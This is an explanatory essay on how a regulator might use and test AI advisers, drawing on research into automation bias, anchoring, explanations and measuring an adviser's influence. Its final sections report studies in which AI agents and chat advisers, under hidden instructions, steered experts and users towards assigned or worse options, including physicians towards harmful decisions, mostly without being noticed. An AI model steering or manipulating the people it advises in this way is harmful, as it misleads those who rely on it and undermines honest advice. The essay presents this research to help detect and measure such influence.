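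The project involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In a direct comparison, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement among members also rose by about eight percentage points. The successful statements included dissenting views while still reflecting the majority view. The researchers reproduced the main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample.

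A preference of 56% is modest, but a system that does about as well as a person and can serve hundreds of groups at once would still be useful. The more serious objections concern what the statements leave out. Melanie Garson, a conflict resolution expert at University College London, told The Guardian in 2024 that some minorities may be too small to influence a statement even though it mainly affects them. She also noted that participants have no chance to explain their feelings and so develop empathy with one another. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that the system does not check facts or keep a discussion on topic.

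The lack of fact-checking is a large gap when the decision concerns safety. Suppose four of the official's colleagues favour restrictions and a fifth, an engineer, objects because the developer cannot enforce them. All five might endorse a statement that the regulator should impose restrictions "with appropriate technical safeguards". They would then agree more than before, but the engineer's objection, which should have ended the discussion, would be reduced to a vague phrase. The regulator would do better to use the system to find out where its staff disagree, and to keep the original objections beside the statement.

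Some of the same researchers have since tried replacing some participants with language models. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett et al., 2025) trained models to imitate individual participants and found that they could plausibly stand in for them in this kind of exercise. An official with two days could in principle consult simulated hospital managers, but a simulation built from managers' past statements is unlikely to include a problem that arose only this week. The official could phone a few real managers in an afternoon.

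### Scoring a list without an answer key

Nearly all these experiments gave people a statement to judge or a fixed set of answers to choose from. Hardly any measured whether an adviser had found something important that nobody else had thought of. This is harder to score than a forecast, which can be checked once the outcome is known, because nobody ever has a full list of what mattered to a decision.

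Experts can check whether each item on an adviser's list is true and relevant. They can't directly count the items that the adviser missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and they solve it by catching fish twice and seeing how many turn up both times. Suppose the adviser lists 12 relevant considerations, a panel of people independently lists 10, and 6 are on both lists. The panel's list contains half of the adviser's items, so it probably contains about half of all the items there are. The estimated total is

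12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the two lists contain 16 items, so about four are still missing. But the method assumes that the lists are independent and that every item is equally easy to find. If the adviser and the panel both think of the obvious points and miss the obscure ones, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. With 10 items in common, the estimated total would be 12, and the regulator would conclude that nothing was missing.

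Another test uses past decisions whose decisive factor became known only later. The tester gives the adviser the file as it stood at the time and checks whether the factor appears near the top of its list. As with the historical test proposed for forecasts, the adviser may already know the answer from its training. The regulator could avoid this problem by taking a recent, unpublished case, removing one fact that changed the outcome, and seeing whether the adviser asks for it. None of these tests shows how well the adviser would do on a danger that people have not yet recognised.

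### Can AI tell which considerations matter?

Finding considerations is only useful if the adviser can also judge which ones are important. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured a closely related skill, telling good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones. Nobody knows in advance which proposal will succeed, so the standard was the opinions of experienced researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts that each described a safety problem. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers agreed with that researcher about which proposal was better an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60%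 of the time, and the other models were close to chance.

With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different prompts, but its overall score implies that it agreed on only about four of the 18 pairs that answered the same prompt. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the prompt, although they were instructed not to. When the researchers removed the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but this fault is worrying in an adviser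 that is supposed to notice what the official did not ask about, because it may rank overlooked points below those closest to the official's question.

The human standard is less reliable than the 77% figure suggests. Before the discussions, experts agreed with one another 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Afterwards they agreed 49% of the time overall, so the discussions did not bring experts in general closer to colleagues outside their pair. Agreement reached 68% only among judgements that researchers still held with strong confidence after the discussion, and filtering for large score gaps raised it further. A regulator that consults experts should therefore ask how confident they are after they have heard an objection.

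In an online discussion of *TASTE*, readers objected that the researchers could talk to each other while the models could not, and that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. This correction is reasonable, but it does not change the models' scores.

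AI judgement looks much stronger where results can show whether it was right. In *TasteVal* (2026), which covers experiments whose outcomes can be scored, the best model did better than the expert baseline. Developers can train a model on such scores, but they have no comparable signal for whether a regulator has overlooked something.

Results from open-ended research are mixed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on literature up to 2025, with the papers that human researchers published in 2026. The AI was better at finding the directions that researchers went on to pursue than at developing concrete approaches, which was its main weakness. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found nearly the opposite in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to pick better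 questions. The two tests used different standards, and a model can match the questions that a field is already asking without finding the better ones that the official needs.

*IdeaTaste* also found that expert reviewers, who did not know which proposals came from AI, gave the lowest marks to AI ideas that no human paper shared. Experts can undervalue unfamiliar ideas, so some of these may be better than their marks. But an official who receives an unfamiliar consideration from an AI adviser should expect it to be wrong more often than a familiar one, and should check it before acting on it or rejecting it.

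### When the list is too long

An AI adviser can list thirty considerations in seconds, but the official using it may have time to look into only six. If one of the thirty is decisive and the list is in no particular order, the decisive one has a 20% chance of being among the first six.

Ranking the list helps less than one would hope. Suppose the adviser places the decisive item above any other given item with probability q. Among n items, its average position is

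1 + (n − 1)(1 − q).

With thirty items and q = 0.6, the best model's score on the safety proposals, the decisive item is at about position 13. With q = 0.77, the experts' score, it is at about position 8, still outside the first six. These positions are only illustrative, because judging considerations is a different task from judging proposals. But they show why shortening the list is not enough by itself, since an adviser that cuts thirty items to ten with the same poor judgement will often cut the decisive one.

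Weak items can do harm even when people read everything. *The Dilution Effect* (Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley, 1981) showed that adding irrelevant details about a person made people give less weight to the relevant ones. A minor point about the developer's press statement could similarly make the official take the probe of the second firm less seriously.

It is safer to sort the list by whether an item could change the choice. In the invented brief, using a base rate of 15% instead of the forecast 20% lowers the expected loss from waiting from 20 units to 15. Waiting is still worse than the partial suspension, which has an expected loss of 8, so the base rate can go in an appendix. But if the developer's customer list is incomplete and the chance of an incident after the partial suspension is 12% instead of 4%, the expected loss rises from 8 to 16 and ordinary restrictions become the better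 option. The doubt about the customer list therefore belongs on the first page, along with the name of someone who can check the list by tomorrow.

This test can't sort considerations that nobody can put a number on, such as whether the regulator has the legal power to suspend a model for only some customers. An adviser that favours one option could also choose figures that put the objections to that option in the appendix. The official should therefore have a colleague read the appendix, preferably one who has not seen the first page.

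## Presenting advice so that people can tell when it is wrong

An adviser can put the right item on the first page and still lead the official astray, because people do not weigh everything on a screen equally. Suppose the official's own estimate of the chance of a second incident is 5%, and withdrawing the model is worth its cost above 10%. The page opens with the adviser's 20%. Psychologists measure the pull of such a number as the weight of advice:

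weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. People usually move about 30% of the way towards advice, according to research cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). That would take the official to 9.5%, and the model would stay in use. If the official moved halfway, to 12.5%, the model would be withdrawn. By changing how far someone moves towards the advice, its presentation can therefore change their decision even if they never meant to follow the adviser.

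### Between the screen and the decision

Psychologists call the pull of an early number on later estimates anchoring. It is sensible for an official to move halfway towards an adviser's estimate if the two are about equally accurate and work from different evidence. It becomes a mistake when people move as far towards bad advice as towards good advice.

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and omission. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice without checking it, such as an adviser's mistaken claim about who chose the wrong setting. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, if the brief leaves out the model's probe of a second firm, the official may never check whether there was one.

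Advice can also stop people from looking for other evidence, especially when it comes with an explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with an AI's help. When the AI's answer was wrong, they wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time if it came without an explanation or sources, but only 28% of the time if it came with an explanation.

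Fluent prose makes wrong advice harder to notice, because readers find it hard to tell whether they have understood an explanation or just read a smooth one. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment with 301 people in which longer explanations made them more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

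An official who lacks evidence should be able to say so and ask for more. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit they don't know. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

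The table gives the share of questions on which people declined to answer.

| Experiment | How people got the advice | No money at stake: without AI / with AI | Money at stake: without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, live | 36% / 6% | – |
| 1b | On request, from saved answers | 44% / 3% | – |
| 2 | On request, with confidence ratings | 17% / 1% | 21% / 2% |
| 3 | On request, with reminders of any stakes | 32% / 2% | 41% / 8% |
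| 4 | Automatically | 35% / 1% | 39% / 7% |

When no money was at stake, people who could use the AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people who could not. Those with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so its advice must have replaced some correct answers they would otherwise have given. Experiment 2 also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. With the AI, confidence rose from 30 to 76 when no money was at stake and from 38 to 74 when money was at stake.

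When money was at stake, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In experiment 3, these payments reduced requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raised accuracy with AI from 11% to 16%. People with AI still declined only 8% of the time. Under this payment rule, answering earns money on average only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The averages imply that people without AI lost about half a cent per question and people with AI lost about 6 cents.

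Marcoccia and colleagues expected AI advice to weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but found no sign of this. AI had a large effect on declining and money had a small one, and neither effect depended on whether the other factor was present.

An experiment in which the advice is always wrong cannot show how an ordinary adviser would affect people's decisions overall. If an adviser is right 90% of the time, someone who stops saying "I don't know" and follows it will usually be better off. The participants may also have had good reason to expect an AI to know about films. They had ten cents at stake, less than an official who has to defend a decision in public. The results also don't cover choices with no correct answer, such as how much risk to accept.

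The experiments show that people failed to notice when the advice was bad. A better model would reduce this problem but not remove it. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest film question, though they often got the others right. An official is probably least able to catch an error on the hardest questions.

### Experts and time pressure

Film trivia is very different from professional work, so the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues is a useful comparison. Its 28 participants were nearly all pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a working detector, very accurate on about half of the images but with substantial errors on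 the rest.

The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But laboratories also need to know whether a sample contains at least 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38, or about 7% of all AI-aided estimates.

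The experts' estimates got closer to the truth on average, but at the threshold, switching towards the AI did more harm than good. A regulator that acts when a risk reaches 10% could have the same problem, and would miss it if it looked only at average error.

The 7% figure is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the risk when the AI is wrong is higher. However, pathologists' estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal, and no group made its estimates twice without AI, so some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway.

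Time pressure seemed to make these harmful changes worse, with an average error of 28 points instead of 19, but it did not make them more common. There were 19 with the countdown and 19 without. With the countdown, experts also gave more weight to the AI's estimate (0.48, up from 0.41) and less to their own (0.50, down from 0.57). More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

### Why explanations often fail

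Showing people an AI's reasoning does not necessarily help them spot its flaws. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested explanations with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. The AI's advice was right for 75% of the cars. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

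People made better decisions with explanations, but there was no sign that they had become better at spotting errors. When a question has two possible answers, people who accept an extra share d of all advice, right and wrong alike, change their accuracy by

d × p − d × (1 − p) = d(2p − 1),

where p is how often the AI is right. With p at 75%, accepting 10 more of every 100 pieces of advice adds five right decisions, even though nobody has become more discerning. With p at 50% it adds none.

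Some participants also saw separate verdicts that the AI had based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. These participants rejected wrong advice less often, 35.8% of the time instead of 41.9%. The effect came from cars on which the two verdicts agreed, although Mishra and colleagues had picked the cars so that agreement was no evidence of accuracy. Seeing the verdicts disagree might have prompted a closer look, but it had no effect. A line in the official's brief such as "logs and interviews agree" could be just as persuasive, whether or not the agreement is evidence that the advice is right.

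*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that sources worked better than explanations. The AI in that experiment was right half the time, so people's overall accuracy is the average of their accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| What came with the AI's answer | People accepted right answers | People accepted wrong answers | People's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
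| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Links were the only addition that clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers, and adding an explanation undid most of that benefit. Even with links, people accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers. They clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time, and the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. People also did better when an explanation contradicted itself, as when the AI claimed that Brazil has over two-thirds of South America's population and then gave figures that come to about half.

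### When explanations do help

Links and visible contradictions make errors easy to find. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of being right. They think most explanations fail to reduce overreliance because checking them takes about as much work as doing the task.

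Five studies with 731 people tested whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI. Participants had to find the way out of a maze with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time and explained its answer by highlighting a path. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighting did not reduce overreliance on small mazes, which people could easily solve on their own. It did reduce overreliance on the largest mazes, because following a coloured line was much easier than searching for the exit. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help on medium mazes, since people had to trace them step by step. Higher pay for right answers also reduced overreliance.

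The mazes were a favourable test because every wrong explanation contained a fault that anyone could see. The explanation for a wrong forecast may have no visible fault. The principle is still useful to the regulator. An official would need as long to check three paragraphs on why the customer's setting caused the break-in as to investigate afresh, but would need only a minute to check a link to the log entry that shows when the setting changed.

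This may also explain why the best design depends on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested several kinds of support on two tasks, with an AI that was right on 60% of the questions. On logic questions from a law-school admission test, AI-written explanations raised people's accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, well above the AI's own score. People accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, up from 27.5%.

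On visual pattern puzzles, explanations did not clearly help more than the answer alone. People who read them corrected 16% of the AI's errors, while those who saw probabilities corrected 38%, though that difference could be due to chance. This may be because a reader can check a written argument line by line against the wording of a logic question, but checking a verbal description of a visual pattern may be about as hard as solving the puzzle. That reason is plausible but unproven, because each group had only 20 people and the two tasks used different AI models.

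### Confidence figures

Showing people the AI's confidence may not improve their decisions, for the same reason that routing can fail. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people followed high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases the AI was unsure about.

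Hedged wording has a similar weakness. In the same paper, it made people less confident and less willing to accept advice, but no more accurate. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's stated confidence poorly predicted whether people switched to its answer, and the quality of its explanation mattered more.

People can learn to interpret badly calibrated confidence figures if they get enough feedback. Participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026) repeatedly guessed from an AI's confidence whether its answer was right, and saw each time whether they had guessed correctly. They learned to correct for overconfident and underconfident AIs, and even for one that was less accurate when it was more confident. An official who handles a few serious incidents a year will never get that much practice, so the regulator could print the adviser's record beside the forecast, for example that incidents followed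 9 of its 60 past forecasts near 20%.

### Whose judgement comes first

Designers can also make people think before they can accept advice. A cognitive forcing function might make them wait, ask for the advice, or commit to their own answer first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

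In the best-known test with AI, by Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, cognitive forcing made people accept wrong advice less often. But Vasconcelos and colleagues note that it also made them accept correct advice less often, and that people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations in judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse, and warns of alert fatigue among doctors.

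Offering advice only on request gave no protection in the film experiments. People asked for it on about five of the six questions, and they stopped saying "I don't know" almost as completely as those who got the advice automatically.

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's seems to make them hold on to wrong answers as well as right ones. In another study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose only from 37.0% to 49.8%, even though the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. The more confident people were at the start, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting answer.

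The regulator still needs a provisional estimate to measure whether the adviser helps, but the official could note beside the estimate what evidence would change it. That might make the estimate easier to give up.

The position of a summary also affects how much it influences people. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people rate four products after reading an AI summary and a set of customer reviews. The summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came first, and by about 0.4 when it came after the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

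People also underestimated how much the summary influenced them. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in only 16% of cases, although it had influenced them more than the reviews in about 28%. A warning to be sceptical may not help people who believe they are already discounting the AI.

The summaries in this experiment were unusually one-sided. The results also measure influence rather than error, because there is no correct opinion of a dog leash. Still, showing the incident report before the adviser's summary takes the regulator almost no effort, though the order makes no difference if the official has time to read only the summary.

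### Letting the adviser decline

If an adviser answers everything, people lose a useful signal that nobody knows. The regulator could set a rule for when the adviser should give no answer. Suppose right advice brings a gain g over no advice, wrong advice brings a loss c, and the advice is right with probability q. Showing it is worthwhile only if qg > (1 − q)c, which means

q > c / (g + c).

If wrong advice does four times as much harm as right advice does good, the adviser should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

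There is little direct evidence on how people respond to an adviser that declines to give advice. The closest is Cohen and colleagues' calculation for the visual puzzles, which used the AI's answer when its two highest probabilities were far apart and the person's answer otherwise. This rule scored 69.5%, against 60.5% for people who saw the probabilities and decided every case themselves. But the score was calculated afterwards from existing answers, and people had seen the AI's probabilities even in the cases left to them. Like routing, any such rule also depends on how reliable the AI's confidence scores are.

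If an AI adviser gives no warning, an official may assume there is no danger. When the adviser cannot make a forecast, it should therefore say so, explain why (for example, "The records contain no comparable incident"), and name the evidence it would need to make one.

### Rejecting good advice

Many of these designs make people rely on the AI less, which is the wrong change if they already reject too much good advice. In the used-car experiment, people rejected right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. The AI was right in 75% of trials, so people rejected 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice. They had some ability to tell the two apart, but their accuracy was between 62% and 67%, depending on the design, and they would have reached 75% by always following the AI.

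The pathologists were also reluctant to change a judgement when the AI disagreed, whether or not the AI was right. Overconfidence may be one reason. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites a study of 249 people in which those who overrated their own competence tended to reject advice they should have accepted. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" would probably lead such people to reject even more good advice. Showing them what happened when they rejected advice in the past might help.

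No way of presenting AI advice is a safe default. In the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, attempts to improve reliance had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six.

### Choosing a presentation

The regulator therefore has to test presentations on its own staff and its own kind of case. A short procedure would be:

1. Decide which claims the official can check in the time available, and put a link to the exact record beside each one. Cut any explanation that takes as long to check as the question itself.
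2. Show the incident report first, then ask for a provisional estimate, then show the advice. Allow "I don't know" as an estimate, and keep this step for serious cases so that it doesn't become a chore.
3. Try at least two versions on past cases with known answers, under a realistic deadline and with some wrong advice included.
4. Count how often staff reject right advice and accept wrong advice, multiply each count by the harm it would do, and choose the version with the lower total.

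Suppose the advice is right in 80 of 100 past cases. With long explanations, staff reject 8 pieces of right advice and accept 14 pieces of wrong advice, for a total of 22 errors. With links and a provisional estimate, they reject 14 and accept 9, for a total of 23. If accepting wrong advice does three times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the weighted totals are 8 + 3 × 14 = 50 and 14 + 3 × 9 = 41, so the version with links does less harm despite the extra error. A gap this small could be due to chance, so the regulator should keep counting both kinds of error after it has chosen a version.

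Staff ratings are a poor substitute for these counts, given that people in the 2021 experiment did best with the designs they liked least. Other signs are more useful once the adviser is in use:

| Sign of failure | Likely cause | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Officials hardly ever say "I don't know" or ask for more evidence | The advice ends the search too early | Show the advice later, and let the adviser decline |
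| Officials accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice | The presentation persuades without helping anyone check | Shorten explanations and keep the sources |
| Final estimates move equally far towards strong and weak forecasts | Anchoring | Show the adviser's record on similar cases beside the number |
| Officials stop opening links | Checking takes too long | Link to the passage, not the whole document |
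| Provisional estimates are blank or always the same | The step has become a routine | Ask for them in fewer cases |
| Most rejections of advice turn out to be mistakes | Underreliance | Show officials the results of their past rejections |

The regulator can spot unopened links and blank estimates within days, but it can't compare right advice with wrong advice until the outcomes are known, which may take months or never happen.

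## Checking whether the adviser steers the decision

An adviser can also influence officials in ways that no outcome will show to be wrong. Suppose that 6 of 40 earlier break-ins by AI models led to another within a month, a base rate of 15%. Of the 16 cases in which the model was running a customer's network, 4 led to another, a base rate of 25%. Both counts are defensible. If the official would restrict the model if the base rate is above 20%, the adviser can change the decision by influencing which cases the official counts.

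An adviser that favours one option could steer officials towards it and still pass every accuracy test. Counting how often officials agree with the adviser doesn't reveal the steering either, because they might have picked the same option without its advice.

### Setting the lean at random

A coin flip can separate influence from agreement. The testers pick a judgement call with two defensible options, A and B, and flip a coin for each participant to decide which one the adviser will favour. They then calculate

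influence = share choosing A when the adviser favours A − share choosing A when it favours B.

An adviser that nobody listens to scores about zero, and one that everybody follows scores 100 percentage points. If the two groups are the same size, this is the same as

influence = 2 × (share of choices that match the lean) − 1.

A match rate of 50% means the adviser has no influence, and a match rate of 86% means an influence of 72 percentage points. If nobody picks an option just to defy the adviser, then the adviser's lean determined 72% of the choices. People would have made the other 28% the same way whichever option the adviser favoured.

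A small office can run this test if it is looking for a large effect. If ten officials make four choices each and the adviser has no influence, its view will match between about 35% and 65% of their choices in 19 out of 20 such tests. The regulator should use exercises rather than live cases, and tell staff in advance that the adviser in some exercises has an assigned view. That warning will probably make them more sceptical than usual, so the test may understate the adviser's normal influence.

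### Fifty analysts and a farming cooperative

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported a randomised trial of that assumption. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an action caused, each worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

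The analysts had data on a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advice service. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend rolling it out or discontinuing it. The board wanted a gain of about 3–4% but had not said how to measure productivity, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

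Coin flips determined which option the agent favoured on four analytical choices and on the recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to raise its view when the work reached each choice and to make the best honest case for it. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its view if the evidence clearly contradicted it.

| Choice | Options | Analysts who followed the lean |
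|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | Equal, or in proportion to production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Changes before and after enrolment, or a direct comparison with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or the whole membership | 81% |

Analysts followed the adviser's lean on 86% of these choices. The estimated influence was 72 points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect. However, a trial of 50 people could easily miss moderate differences.

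KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent took a side before the analyst did on 77% of the choices. On 39%, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives, and the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option.

Forming a view beforehand gave analysts limited protection against being steered by the agent. In the 38 cases where the analyst stated a preference before the agent did, the analyst switched 60% of the time if the agent disagreed and 6% if it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan before bringing in the agent. The agent argued for different options on two of the choices, and the analyst accepted both in a one-line reply.

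### What the analysts said afterwards

The analysts later explained each choice without access to the conversation. In their explanations, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent's lean every time were about as confident as the rest (71 versus 73 on a 100-point scale). According to Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, six participants guessed that the study was about AI's influence on decisions, but none suspected a coin flip.

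The analysts were not necessarily hiding anything. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, and the survey asked why they had chosen one option over the other. They could honestly answer with a good argument even if the agent had suggested it first. The figures don't show whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they simply went along with it.

Officials' written reasons are a poor way to find out how much an adviser influenced them. This problem is older than AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The altered prices influenced the agents' valuations as strongly as the students', but the students admitted the influence and most of the agents denied it.

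### How small choices settled the recommendation

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller and less certain effect. When the agent favoured rolling the service out, 54% of analysts recommended a rollout, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing. The planned analysis put the effect at 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The lean may also have made analysts more willing to recommend a policy that their own estimate contradicted, but that 23-point effect was uncertain too (p = 0.110).

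Yet the coin flips for the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

These results are consistent because the analysts' earlier choices had largely determined their recommendations. Each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3–4%. If one analyst's choices lead to an estimate of 6% and another's to 1%, an agent that argues for discontinuing the service will have trouble convincing the first analyst, and the second will already have reached that conclusion.

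The 82% comes from an exploratory analysis of at most 50 recommendations, so a repeat of the trial could give a noticeably lower figure. The mechanism should still worry a regulator, because an official who keeps the final decision but lets the adviser choose the base rate and define what counts as an incident may have little left to decide.

### Fewer serious flaws, and some limits

The agent looked excellent by the usual standard of counting errors. A blind review found serious flaws in method or code in 3 of the 50 analyses done with it (6%), and in 6 of the 11 done without it (55%). The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. But 新智元 reports that the 11 analysts had chosen to work without AI, so the comparison was not randomised. The gap is too large to be explained by chance, but people who turn down an AI agent may differ from those who accept one, so the figures don't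 show how much of the improvement the agent caused.

A regulator who only counted errors would have approved this agent without seeing that its views, which were chosen by coin flip, determined most of the analysis. A regulator therefore needs to measure an adviser's influence separately, even when the adviser clearly reduces mistakes.

The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan after 17 analysts had already started. This timing matters little for the 72-point effect, but it matters more for the 17-point effect, which is uncertain. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. An official who has handled many AI incidents may hold firmer views than they did.

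The agent also had orders to take a side. An ordinary adviser has no such orders, but it isn't neutral either. When the researchers ran an agent without an assigned lean, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. To see what a default like this could do, let s be the share of choices that the adviser settles, q how often it favours A, and r how often people choose A when it does not sway them. Then

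share choosing A = s·q + (1 − s)·r.

With s = 0.72, q = 0.9 and r = 0.5, the result is about 0.79, so experts who would split evenly on their own would split about 79 to 21 with this adviser. This assumes that an agent with only a default persuades people as well as one told to argue, which the trial did not test.

Agents sometimes take more than one approach to a question. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each on the question of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, which 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many versions of the analysis as Codex. A default lean may matter less when the agent can report many analyses than when it has to pick one.

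### Advisers with a hidden aim

In the cooperative trial, both options were defensible and the agent was honest. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested advisers that secretly promoted a worse option. *PNAS* published the final version in September 2026.

The 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or personal problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. For each decision, they rated four options, talked to an adviser and rated the options again. One option was best, and the other three had built-in faults, such as a low price with a hidden subscription.

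All the advisers used OpenAI's GPT-4o. A neutral version had instructions to serve the user. A second version had a hidden scoring rule that gave it 100 points for steering the user to a particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and none for the best one. A third had the same rule and a list of psychological tactics.

The adviser's hidden aim shifted people's preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for personal problems, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). Adding the tactics did not reliably increase the effect. Between 76% and 87% of people still called the advisers with hidden aims helpful, compared with 87% to 98% for the neutral one. A regulator that judged its adviser by staff satisfaction would therefore probably miss the steering.

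In the preprint, 29% of those who discussed purchases with the adviser that used tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, while nobody did so with the neutral adviser. The decisions were hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own money. But GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may be more persuasive.

Professional expertise may not protect people much from being steered by an AI adviser. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) gave 225 physicians anonymised cases from neurocritical care, their own field. Each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions, one telling it to steer them towards correct options and the other towards harmful ones. Harmful decisions rose from 2% under the first set to 49% under the second, and correct decisions fell from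 83% to 25%. More experienced physicians had no clear advantage. Of the 190 who made at least one harmful decision under the second set, 141 reported nothing unusual about the model's behaviour, and only two physicians suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

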